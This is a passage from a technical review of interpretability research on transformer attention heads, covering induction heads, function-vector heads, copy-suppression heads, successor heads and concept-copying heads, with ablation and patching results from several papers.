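where $\sigma$ squeezes $\alpha$ into the range from 0 to 1. The key at B can then contain information about the preceding A without any previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models also showed the sharp improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier. This is good evidence that matching on the preceding token is enough to produce the improvement in small models. It leaves open whether large models come to rely on other mechanisms as well.

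### A probe of attention alone

If the attention score captured everything about an induction head, it should be the best guide to the training data that creates one. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) provide a test of this in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They retrained small models from the Pythia family, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and used influence functions to estimate how much each training sample strengthened a chosen head. An influence function estimates how a measurement of the model, called the probe, would change if one sample were given slightly more weight in training.

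The study's main probe measures the whole head by adding up, over repeated random sequences, how much its output directly raises the logit of the token that should be copied. The training samples with the most influence were highly repetitive, and many came from XML, LaTeX and program code. Training on extra copies of these samples made the induction head form faster, and ignoring them slowed it down. Repeating or ignoring random samples had little effect.

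Chen and colleagues then replaced the probe with one that measures only prefix matching, which involves only the query and key matrices. The samples it selected did less to speed up the head's formation. The authors conclude that the value and output matrices also matter, because a head that attends to the right token must still copy it.

This result concerns the choice of training samples and doesn't show that the prefix-matching score picks out the wrong heads. The same paper has evidence that supports the score. The researchers gave Pythia-14M a random pattern A B C, then some other tokens, then A B, and measured how far the logit of C fell when they set the induction head's output to zero. They repeated this throughout training, for the ordinary run and for the runs with altered data. The runs ranked in the same order on this measure as on the prefix-matching score. So attention is a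 good proxy for copying for an ordinary induction head in a small model, but not for some other heads, such as the translation head.

### Pattern-preserving ablation

To test whether the model's predictions depend on a head, which neither score measures, Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from the small models. They did this more than 50,000 times across heads and training snapshots.

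An ordinary zero ablation changes the queries, keys and values of later heads, so they may attend to different positions. The main results come from a pattern-preserving ablation, which zeros the head's output but freezes all attention patterns at their values from a run of the intact model. Removing the head can then change what later heads read from each position, but not where they attend.

Ordinary and pattern-preserving ablations differ most for a previous-token head. In the worked example with BOS A B C A, an ordinary ablation of this head lowers the probability of B from 97% to 25%. A pattern-preserving ablation leaves it at 97%, because the induction head keeps its attention pattern from the intact model. A head can therefore be important even if a pattern-preserving ablation of it has little effect, since it may matter only through its influence on where other heads attend.

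In the small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from the induction heads. Ablation is most reliable in these models because, with fixed attention patterns, the heads' contributions simply add together, apart from the final normalisation. Removing most other heads increased the measured in-context learning. The proposed explanation is that a model can predict some tokens either from its general knowledge of language or from the context. When an ablation damages the general knowledge, the context has more left to contribute, and the gap between early and late tokens widens.

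In models with MLP layers, the heads' contributions are no longer additive. Removing a head can shift an MLP layer's input and disrupt its neurons even if the head had no meaningful role there. Conversely, an MLP layer may use two heads but work reasonably well with either one alone.

The authors did not remove heads from their large models. Larger models have more heads, and each test costs more, so the total cost grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33. A model ten times as large takes about 21 times as much computation. Their own grading of the evidence reflects this gap:

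| Claim about in-context learning | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

### Removing heads and blocking their pattern

Crosbie and Shutova removed attention heads from two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked the heads by prefix matching alone and removed the top 1% or 3%, which is about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average output over other text and let the change affect later layers.

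They also measured a different outcome, the number of correct answers the models gave after seeing a few labelled examples in the prompt, a setting called few-shot learning. In one task, the model has to label four letters "Foo" if they repeat a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they are random. In another, "Foo" stands for a fruit followed by an animal and "Bar" for a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The examples never include the first word of the question paired with the same category, so the model cannot answer by finding that word and copying its label.

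Crosbie and Shutova also tried a narrower intervention, leaving the heads in place but preventing them from attending to tokens that had followed tokens similar to the current one. If these heads matter because of induction, this should harm performance about as much as removing them.

| Model and task, with 3% of heads affected | Intact model | Heads removed | Pattern blocked | Random heads removed |
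|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs with two labels | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 88.1% | 72.5% | 61.2% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs with four labels | 77.3% | 41.3% | 37.4% | 73.1% |

The rows with two labels use ten examples, and the row with four labels uses twenty. In every row, removing the high-scoring heads has a far larger effect than removing random heads from the same layers, so the effect isn't just general damage to those layers.

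The blocking results are harder to interpret. In Llama-3-8B, blocking does less damage than removal in these tasks, which suggests that the heads also contribute in other ways. In InternLM2-20B, blocking does more damage, which Crosbie and Shutova take as a sign that the heads depend on their induction pattern. But attention weights must sum to one, so a head that cannot attend to the right tokens has to attend to others and may write something misleading, whereas a head replaced by its average output does not.

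The block also affects more than induction. In the letter tasks, it covers the labels, colons and line breaks of the earlier examples. Any head that attends to the labels would lose information, whether or not it finds them by matching.

Crosbie and Shutova measured how much accuracy on ordinary language tasks improves when the prompt includes ten examples instead of none. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is subjective, removing the top 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B reduced this improvement by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. In hate-speech detection, however, removing the top heads did no more harm than removing random ones. Crosbie and Shutova also point out that such experiments cannot show that induction heads are the only mechanism involved, because the rest of the model remains in place.

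### Induction heads and function-vector heads

A head with a high induction score may also have another function, and the task may depend on that function. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task. For instance, if the examples in a prompt pair English words with their French translations, a function-vector head would write a vector that stands for "translate into French".

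To find these heads, the authors take prompts with worked examples and record each head's average output $\bar a$. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the task, and put the recorded average back into one head at a time. The head's function-vector score is

$$f(\tilde p\mid a:=\bar a)[y]-f(\tilde p)[y],$$

where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for the correct answer $y$. A high score means that the head alone can restore some of what the shuffled examples fail to convey.

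Yin and Steinhardt computed induction and function-vector scores for the heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap at all, and in the rest, the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores are correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads rank about as high on the function-vector score. Removing a large group of induction heads is therefore likely to remove some function-vector heads too.

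In the first round of ablations, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had also found. Removing function-vector heads reduced it even more, especially in larger models. The second round kept the top 2% of function-vector heads whenever induction heads were removed, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it a lot.

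This strongly challenges the idea that few-shot learning in larger models runs mainly on induction, but the control has limits. Keeping the heads that score highly on both measures shows that the model can still do the tasks without the others. It does not show whether the remaining heads contribute through induction, the task summary or both. And where the two top groups share no heads, the exclusion makes no difference until the experimenter removes more than 2% of the heads. In such a model, the exclusion could not explain away an effect of removing only the top 1%, like the one Crosbie and Shutova found in Llama-3-8B. Yin and Steinhardt did not test that model, and their tasks were in natural language, whereas Crosbie and Shutova found the largest effects on artificial patterns, where induction may matter more.

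Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from the choice of measure. When Yin and Steinhardt measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, the ranking reversed. Removing induction heads had the larger effect in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. Induction heads help to predict the repeated names and phrases that are common in long texts. The term "in-context learning" covers both this and working out a task from ten examples, which is a different ability.

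Many function-vector heads have high induction scores early in training, which fall as their function-vector scores rise. Yin and Steinhardt observed no heads changing in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn.

### Redundancy and compensation

Removing one head at a time can understate how much a model depends on a group of similar heads. In the earlier example with two identical induction heads, removing either one lowers the probability of B by only 3 percentage points, while removing both lowers it by 75. Measuring logits instead would help here, because each removal would lower B's logit by the same 4.7. In a real model, however, even logits can mask the importance of individual heads that do similar things, because, as Olsson and colleagues note, the normalisation before the final step rescales whatever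 remains. Removing a whole group of heads together tests for redundancy directly, and researchers have done this in GPT-2.

Bajaj and colleagues removed increasingly large groups of heads from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They showed each model 500 common words in random order, then repeated the middle word and measured the probability the model gave to the word that had followed it in the list. They averaged this over 5,000 orderings so that associations between particular words would cancel out. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, the probability was 4.3% after they removed the top-scoring head, 3.6% after ten heads and 1.4% after a hundred. The decline was uneven but gradual, as one would expect if many heads contribute to the copying.

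Removing a hundred random heads had the opposite effect in seven of their eight models, making the next word more likely. The authors suggest that some other heads may normally counteract this kind of copying. If so, random removal is not a neutral baseline for this task. Comparing it with the removal of induction heads overstates how much those heads contribute, so the intact model is a safer comparison.

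Llama-3.1-8B hardly copied in this test. Its instruction-tuned version assigned the next word a probability of about 0.06%, below the 0.2% of an even guess among the 500 words, and removing heads barely changed this. Yet Llama models contain heads with high prefix-matching scores. Those scores are measured on a repeated block, where a long run of tokens matches the first copy by the middle of the second, whereas only one word matches here. Olsson and colleagues often saw induction heads that match several preceding tokens, and such heads might respond weakly to a single repeated word.

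Bajaj and colleagues then used a task that required copying. The prompt contained lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact repetition, and the model had to repeat the last list. Only the Llama and Qwen models learned this reliably. Removing induction heads from these models hurt performance more than removing random heads, even though the induction heads had seemed to have no effect in another test.

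Other heads may also compensate for a weakened one over the course of training, as well as within a single forward pass, as in self-repair. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this when they altered the training data to strengthen or weaken one induction head. In Pythia-14M, scores changed by at most about 0.1, and mostly in the same direction. In Pythia-160M, one head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models can redistribute the work among heads, though they call this observation preliminary. If heads do compensate during training, a head's importance in a finished model doesn't show what the model would have lost if that head had never formed.

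## A head that attends to a repeated token and lowers its probability

Some heads reduce copying, which may be why Bajaj and colleagues saw more copying after they removed random heads. The best understood is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Both numbers count from zero, so this is the eighth head in the eleventh layer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that when earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text, this head attends to that token and lowers its logit. They call this copy suppression. In their example, "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict a second "love". At "and", head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

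The head does this on ordinary web text too. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions the head affects most, which account for half of its benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, one token from the context was among the ten most likely predictions at the head's input, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits it lowered most.

### Matching the prediction with earlier tokens

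The query of head 10.7 describes the token the model currently predicts will come next, whereas an induction head's query describes the current token. By the time head 10.7 reads the residual stream at "and", earlier components have added a vector that points towards the unembedding of "love", and the head compares this vector with the tokens in the context. This is Q-composition, because the outputs of earlier components enter the query.

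To check this in the weights, McDougall and colleagues computed two token-to-token tables:

$$W_U\,W_{QK}\,E\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_U\,W_{OV}\,E.$$

Here $E$ holds the first MLP layer's output for each token on its own. It replaces the embedding $W_E$ because later parts of GPT-2 small seem to identify tokens by this output. Deleting the original embedding from the residual stream just after that layer lowered the loss from 3.047 to 3.044.

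In the first table, each row stands for a predicted token and each column for a token in the context. The diagonal entry is the largest in its row for 95.72% of the vocabulary, so when the model predicts one of these tokens, the head attends more to that token in the context than to any other. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a strong diagonal could also mean that the head looks for copies of the current token. But when the researchers put $E$ on the query side as well, the diagonal stood out much less.

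The second table, the OV table with $E$ as its input, has a negative diagonal. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative of the roughly 50,000 entries in its column. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". In real text too, when the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten it lowered most in 78.24% of cases. Often the head lowered a closely related token even more, such as the singular of a plural or the same word with a leading space.

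### How much of the head this explains

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything from the head except copy suppression. They restricted its output by keeping only the part of each token's contribution that lowers that token's own logit. They restricted its sources by replacing the contributions of all context tokens with averages, except for the 5% of context tokens that the model predicted most strongly at that point. The share of the head's effect that survives is

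$$1-\frac{\overline{D}_{\text{restricted}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}},$$

where $\overline{D}$ is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions move from those of the intact model. The denominator comes from replacing the head's direct effect on the logits with its average.

Applying both restrictions together preserved 76.9% of the effect. The output restriction alone preserved 81.1%, and the source restriction alone preserved 95.2%. Among the 1% of predictions where the head matters most, applying both preserved 88.1%.

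The result is 82% when measured by the average change in loss but only 45% when measured by the average absolute change, probably because the head is of little use on many predictions. Many other late heads also keep more than half of their effect under these restrictions, but none scores as high as head 10.7 on the combined test.

The evidence is stronger for the head's output than for its attention. The source restriction keeps the head's actual attention weights, so the 95.2% shows which tokens the effect comes from, but not why the head attends to them. When the researchers recalculated the attention using only the part of the query that points towards each context token's unembedding, they recovered 25% of the effect. Allowing for related words and fitting two constants per token raised this to 61%. Another part of the query also matters, but they don't know what it represents.

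### What an attention map leaves out

In the full version of the name task that Adhikari simplified, a sentence about John and Mary breaks off at "Mary gave a bottle of milk to" and should end with "John". Three heads in GPT-2 small, called name movers, attend from "to" to "John" and raise its logit. Head 10.7 also attends to "John" but lowers its logit. A map of attention weights shows the same link for all four heads.

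In the equation of a head, the attention weights don't depend on $W_{OV}$, so a head can attend to a token and lower its probability. In the earlier example BOS A B C A, suppose the OV circuit subtracts 5 logits per unit of attention instead of adding them. The head still puts 94.6% of its attention on B, but the probability of B falls from 97% to 0.3%. The prefix-matching score is the same for both heads because it measures only attention.

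The sign of the OV circuit can distinguish copying heads from suppressing heads. The circuit's diagonal is mostly positive in a copying head and mostly negative in a suppressing one. The eigenvalue statistic and a copying score measured by running the model change sign in the same way. On repeated random tokens, head 10.7 has the most negative induction score of any head in GPT-2 small.

Lowering a repeated token's probability can help or hurt the model's prediction. Lowering "love" improves the prediction in the proverb, but lowering "John" worsens it in the other sentence. On average, head 10.7 reduces GPT-2 small's loss, and removing the head's direct effect changes the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident.

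The head's suppression also depends on the output of earlier copying heads, called name movers. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to head 10.7 with activations from other prompts, its attention to the two names became nearly equal. This complicates ablation, because removing a copying head also weakens the suppression that normally opposes it. After the researchers removed the three name movers, head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10, accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads.

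A suppressing head can appear to recall facts. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-2 a false statement, such as that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and then prompted it for the same fact. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which earlier work had called "factual recall heads", favoured the true answer, and multiplying their attention to the false one by ten made true answers most frequent. But when the prompt contained the true fact, strengthening the heads could suppress the true answer too. This supports the view that the heads suppress copying in general rather than detect falsehoods.

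### Negative copying heads in small models

In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, Bhargav and Gu (2024) found negative copying in a transformer with three layers of eight heads. The model predicts sequences of vectors in which each vector follows from the previous one by $a_n=c\,a_{n-1}+d$, and it has to work out $c$ and $d$ from the sequence.

The first layer roughly estimates the next vector by adding about 2.1 to 2.5 times the previous vector to the current one. The third layer corrects this estimate. In its heads, the QK circuit resembles the identity matrix, so the attention score is roughly the dot product of the current estimate and an earlier one. The OV circuit resembles the negative identity, so the heads subtract earlier estimates that are similar to the current one. Bhargav and Gu call them negative similarity heads, and the eigenvalue statistic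 confirms the negative sign. If the sequence alternates in direction, every second vector is similar to the current one, so the attention map looks like a checkerboard.

To test the QK circuit, they replaced it in five of the eight heads with the closest approximation to an identity matrix that a 64-dimensional head allows in a 128-dimensional stream. They filled the query matrix with random numbers and used its pseudoinverse for the keys, so each head compared vectors along a random half of the dimensions. The mean squared error stayed at 0.0001. This fits the explanation, but without the error for an arbitrary QK matrix, we can't tell how much these heads depend on attending to the right vectors.

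Both this model and head 10.7 compare a provisional prediction with earlier positions and subtract the match. A head can have a negative OV diagonal without doing this. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer model with two heads to sort lists of numbers in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were close together, one head learned to copy and the other developed a negative diagonal. The second head can't respond to the first head's output because they run in parallel. It also made the model more confident, whereas head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small less confident.

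### Copying before suppression during training

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) examined how copying and suppression develop in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They used the same name task, in which the right answer is the name mentioned only once. They measured how often the correct name had a higher logit than the repeated one, so guessing would score 50%.

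Early in training, the models did worse than guessing. The 160M model's accuracy fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 of 143,000 and later recovered to nearly 100%. Its logit difference, the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's, was −0.75 at the lowest point and +3.79 at the end. Its loss on ordinary text kept falling throughout the dip. Accuracy also dipped in nine more 160M runs with other random seeds, data orders or initial weights, to 27.7% on average. The dip concerns only the choice between the two names. At that point, the model's top prediction was neither name on 98.67% of prompts.

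To find the heads responsible, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output in turn. They selected the heads whose replacement made the correct name more likely and increased its lead over both the repeated name and an unrelated one. They then tested this fixed set on new names and sentences, replacing each selected head's output at the last token with its average over prompts in which no name repeats. The logit difference improved in all three models and in a 160M model they had trained separately. In the released 160M model, it rose by 1.09 on another set of prompts, while none of 200 control sets of similar heads raised it by more than 0.06. In the separately trained model, however, the best control set came within 0.01 of the selected set.

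This shows that the heads favour the repeated name, but they may be reacting to the repetition in some way other than copying. A second test changes only what the heads read. Suppose "John" appears at both mentions. The researchers ran another prompt with "Tom" at the first mention and "John" still at the second, then inserted only the selected heads' value vectors at the first mention into the original run. The heads should now favour "Tom" if they copy the name they read, but still favour "John" if they merely react to repetition.

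| Model at its lowest point | Selected heads | Averaging outputs: change in logit difference | Replacing values: original name's logit | Replacing values: new name's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 21 | +0.804 | −2.025 | +2.257 |
| 160M, retrained | 12 | +0.180 | −0.478 | +0.550 |
| 410M | 17 | +0.285 | −0.732 | +0.754 |
| 1B | 22 | +0.381 | −0.364 | +0.417 |

In every model, the new name gained about as much support as the original name lost. This is strong evidence that the selected heads together carry the name's identity. It doesn't show that each of them does, and part of the effect may pass through later heads, because the rest of the model computes from the changed values.

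Dahiya and Blondin also looked for copying in a more conventional way. They took the five heads that wrote most strongly in favour of the repeated name and checked whether these heads attended to it and whether their OV circuits mapped it to its own output direction. Four of the five passed in the 160M model, and all five did in each of the larger ones. Dahiya and Blondin treat this only as supporting evidence and warn that a head's output direction can decode as copying without causing the behaviour.

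Their evidence for the warning comes from a related case. At the second mention of the name, they found a direction in the residual stream that distinguishes repeated names from new ones. Removing this direction should have helped if it caused the wrong preference, but accuracy in the 160M model fell from 31.7% to 29.0%, and to 23.0% when they subtracted four times as much. Removing random directions made almost no difference. Because the direction was found in the residual stream rather than in a head's output, the experiment illustrates the danger but doesn't show that any particular copying head had been misidentified.

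### Why the models recover

The recovery coincides with the development of a head that suppresses the repeated name. In the fully trained 160M model, head 8.9 puts 93% of its attention on the second mention of that name and lowers its logit. At the lowest point of the dip, it put less than 1% of its attention there, but a thousand steps later it put 85%. Head 8.9 improves the answer because it lowers the logit of the wrong name, whereas head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the logit of the correct name on this task.

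Dahiya and Blondin tested whether the early head lacked suitable weights or suitable inputs. They copied the finished head's weights into the early model and computed the head's output from the early model's activations. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, which is 35% of the way to its final value. The same procedure closed 68% of the gap in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model. Multiplying the early head's output by sixteen left the 160M model below chance, so the head was not already doing the same thing weakly. Its weights had to change, but the early model's activations were already good enough for the new weights to partly work.

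Related reversals appeared in other models. In two GPT-2 models trained by others, information about the repetition from the first MLP layer was harmful early in training and helpful later, but the head that would later suppress the repeated token had almost no effect early on. In the open model OLMo-1B, the activations at the second mention changed from slightly harmful to helpful. A test of subject-verb agreement showed no such reversal. Dahiya and Blondin tested the copying account only in the Pythia models, and they don't know why copying develops first there. All ten of their small models went through a similar dip on a toy task where copying the last symbol was usually right but a rarer pattern required a different answer. This suggests that a training set dominated by copying can be enough to cause a dip.

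## How the value input decides what is copied

Dahiya and Blondin changed which name a group of copying heads favoured by replacing only their value vectors at one position. A head computes its value vector from the residual stream, and above the first layer the stream contains more than the token's embedding. Write $r^{(l)}_j$ for everything that layer $l$ adds at position $j$. If a head in layer $L$ puts all its attention on that position, it adds

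$$W_UW_{OV}\,x_j=W_UW_{OV}W_E\,t_j+\sum_{l<L}W_UW_{OV}\,r^{(l)}_j$$

to the logits, leaving normalisation aside. The first term is the token's column in the full OV circuit, and in a one-layer model it is the only term. For a head halfway up a 32-layer model, the second term includes the output of about sixteen layers, and it can change what the head copies.

### Copying a word from its last token

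Language models split many words into several tokens. Llama-2-7b, for example, splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". Earlier layers tend to collect the meaning of a whole word at its last token, so the vector at "ane" can carry the meaning of "windowpane" even though the embedding of "ane" does not. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identify heads that copy this meaning. They call them concept induction heads, to distinguish them from ordinary token induction heads, which copy one token at a time.

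The researchers use activation patching to find both kinds. The first prompt contains random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". After a line break, the same random tokens repeat, followed by "w". The second prompt has the same ending but different tokens before the line break, so there is nothing to copy. They run the model on the second prompt and insert one head's output from the first prompt at the position just before the final "w".

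At that position, the next token is "w", so a head that copies one token would write only about "w". The researchers instead measure the probability of "ax" one position later. If it rises, the head's output probably contained information about the rest of the word. The concept-copying score is the average rise over a set $\mathcal{C}$ of 1,024 multi-token names and terms:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\Bigl(P(c_2\mid\text{head patched})-P(c_2\mid\text{no patch})\Bigr).$$

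The token-copying score uses random tokens in place of the word and measures the probability of the first random token at the patched position.

A head that copied arbitrary lists of tokens could also get a high concept-copying score, so Feucht and colleagues measured how much patching raised the probability of the second token in a random list. In all four of their models, the largest effect for random lists was at most a third of the largest effect for real words.

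The concept-copying scores are small in absolute terms. Head 14.1 has the highest score in Llama-2-7b, about ten times that of the next head, but patching it raises the probability of the word's second token by only 0.11 percentage points. The scores are useful for ranking heads, but they don't show that the model depends on those heads.

The concept heads are concentrated in the early-middle layers, while the token heads are more scattered and occur more often in late layers. Few heads score highly on both measures. The two scores are uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated in the other three models.

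The two kinds also attend to different positions. When "windowpane" comes next, the token heads attend to "window" and the concept heads to "ane". In Llama-2-7b, a head's token-copying score correlates with its attention to the next token (r = 0.63), and its concept-copying score correlates with its attention to the last token of the word (r = 0.44). Some heads do both. Head 11.2, for example, has the third-highest token-copying score but also attends to last tokens.

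However, two heads can both attend to "ane" and copy different information. After "window" and "p", a token head should also attend to "ane", because "ane" comes next. Both kinds of head then read the same vector, but their OV circuits respond to different parts of it. A table computed from raw embeddings shows what a concept head would do with the embedding of "ane", but the head copies other information from the vector.

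### Removing token heads and concept heads

Feucht and colleagues then removed groups of the highest-scoring heads by mean ablation. They gave the models a list of ten words followed by a matching list with the last entry missing. The second list contained English translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies of the words. In another version, both lists contained the same random tokens, so the models could not use their meaning.

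| Model | Training tokens | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2 trillion | Copying of random tokens fails, other tasks survive | Translation, synonyms and antonyms get worse, copying survives |
| Llama-3-8B | Over 15 trillion | Similar, but capitalisation also suffers | Similar, but capitalisation also suffers |
| OLMo-2-7b | 4 trillion | Similar to Llama-2-7b | Copying of random tokens also suffers |
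| Pythia-6.9b | 0.3 trillion | Translation, synonyms and antonyms also suffer | Tasks that need meaning suffer far more than copying |

Llama-2-7b could still copy English words after losing either group of heads, because the other is enough for that task. The separation is much weaker in Pythia-6.9b. The authors have no good explanation, but they note that this model was trained far less than the others and suggest that the two functions may still be partly fused. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the top concept heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training, which fits this idea.

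Word length doesn't fully explain the difference. When the test used only single-token words, removing concept heads from Llama-2-7b still harmed translation more than copying, although the gap was smaller.

With 32 token heads removed, some models paraphrased text they would normally copy. Llama-2-7b reordered a literary sentence and dropped a phrase but kept its meaning and most of its imagery. Llama-3-8B replaced a Python loop with a shorter expression that did the same thing. The other three models' versions of the code were not equivalent to the original, and OLMo-2-7b changed what the literary sentence was about. The researchers chose 32 because removing that many heads produced paraphrasing without stopping copying altogether, so the examples illustrate the ablation results but are weaker evidence than those results.

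A translation experiment shows more directly what the concept heads write. The researchers recorded the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b translated the word for "child" from Spanish to Italian. They then inserted these outputs into the model while it processed a prompt to translate a different word from Japanese to Chinese, and the model tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". The heads' outputs had therefore carried a meaning that the model could express in another language.

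Function-vector heads, by contrast, carry a summary of the task. Moving their outputs from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one made the model translate the German word into English instead of Russian, though this did not work for every pair of languages. Function-vector heads also overlap with concept-copying heads. In both Llama models, the same head has the highest score for both.

A head that writes meanings in this way could get a low copying score, as the translation head of Olsson and colleagues did.

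### Successor heads

Some heads transform the token they attend to. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, describe heads that raise "Tuesday" when they attend to "Monday", and "3" when they attend to "2". To find them, they compute what they call the effective OV circuit,

$$W_U\,W_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E),$$

where $\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$ is the first MLP layer's output for each token on its own. McDougall and colleagues used the same kind of input for the copy-suppressing head 10.7.

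The test covers numbers, days, months, letters and other ordered sequences. A head passes for "Monday" if that column of the table has a higher value for "Tuesday" than for any other day, including Monday. A successor head is one that passes for more than half the tokens. Gould and colleagues found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though not in every model they tested. In Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0 scored eight times as high as the next-highest head. Since the comparison covers only tokens of the same kind, a head could pass while raising some unrelated word even more.

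The first MLP layer provides the numerical information that these heads use. Gould and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks vectors down into a small number of learned directions, and found one direction for each final digit. The direction for 2 is present in the vectors for "2", "32", "second" and "February". When they fed this direction to head 12.0's OV circuit, the head favoured numbers ending in 3. Some neurons in the first MLP layer also fire for every tenth number.

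They then edited the value input without changing the head's weights. When they replaced the direction for 5 with the one for 7 in the vector for "fifth", the head's highest output among the ordinal words changed from "sixth" to "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20–29 and 53% for months. The edits often failed when the new digit was smaller, because the head is also biased towards larger numbers. They didn't work for days or letters, so the head's output depends on more than the ten directions.

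A small made-up example shows how raw embeddings could hide a successor head. Suppose the vocabulary is Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and Monday follows Wednesday. The embedding puts each day in one of three directions, and the first MLP layer records its place in the sequence in three others. The head reads only the second set of directions and adds 5 logits to the next day. With source tokens in the columns, the two tables are

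$$W_UW_{OV}W_E=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_UW_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&5\\5&0&0\\0&5&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Judging by the raw table, which is all zeros, the head appears to do nothing. If the head instead added 5 to the logit of the day it attends to, it would copy perfectly. The raw table would still be all zeros, but the effective table would become 5 times the identity matrix.

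Even with the right input, the eigenvalue statistic can be misleading. The successor table has a precise function, but its eigenvalues, 5 and −2.5 ± 4.33*i*, add up to zero, so its statistic is 0, close to a random matrix's score.

Real heads can also mix copying with succession. For head 9.1 of GPT-2 small, *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) reports a successor score of 87.37% on the numerals from 1 to 97, compared with an average of 3.29% across heads. The same head has a copying score of 59%. The two scores add up to more than 100%, so the head must favour both the number and its successor for many numerals.

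Head 12.0 of Pythia-1.4B does several things on ordinary text. Gould and colleagues replaced its direct effect with outputs from other texts and examined the predictions that got worse. Succession cases accounted for 33% of the head's benefit, and copying and acronym-completion cases for 11% each. They counted a case as copying if the correct token had already appeared at one of the five positions the head attended to most, which doesn't prove that the head copied it from there. The evidence is more consistent for numbered lists. In all 64 prompts they tested, removing this head lowered the correct number's logit more than removing any other head.

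The attention pattern is a poor way to find successor heads. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) looked for heads that attend to the current item of a sequence in three models with about a billion active or total parameters. In OLMo 1B, the five best candidates were all in the first layer. Heads in that layer read raw embeddings, so they cannot work as Gould and colleagues describe, by using the first MLP layer's output. Removing the five candidates reduced accuracy by 80.5 percentage points, but removing random heads from the same layer reduced it by 57.5 points on average. In OLMoE 1B-7B, removing the five candidates reduced accuracy by only 1.7 points, while removing eight previous-token heads reduced it by 57.6.

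### A copying head in a model of algebra

In pretrained language models, it's hard to separate what a token's embedding contributes from what the context contributes. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studies a model trained so that its embeddings carry no fixed meaning. The model has four layers with eight heads each and reads statements such as "kc = f", meaning that combining elements k and c gives f. The letters stand for different elements in each sequence, so the model has to work out their meaning from the other statements.

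To find the copying heads, the researchers took a sequence that already contained the answer to its final question. They recorded each head's output at the last equals sign and inserted it into a sequence with nothing to copy. The resulting rise in the probability of the answer, called the indirect effect, was 0.91 for head 3.6 and at most 0.08 for every other head.

The same head can copy an answer when the two operands are swapped. If the question is "kc =" and only "ck = f" has appeared, the head attends to that statement and makes f a more likely output, with an indirect effect of 0.48. When both orders have appeared, it attends to the exact match.

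Swapping the operands gives the right answer only if their order doesn't matter. In cyclic groups, where it never matters, head 3.6's top output is correct in 97% of swapped cases. In dihedral groups, where it often matters, the top output is correct in only 32.5% of cases but still matches the most attended token in 97%. The head therefore copies what it attends to, whether or not that is the right answer. When Todd and colleagues inserted a false statement, "kc = j", alongside the true one, the head raised both j and the correct answer, f.

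If there is no statement to copy, head 3.6 often attends to the current position, the final equals sign, and doesn't strongly promote any token. It resembles an induction head that attends to an attention sink when it has nothing to copy, except that head 3.6 attends to the current position instead.

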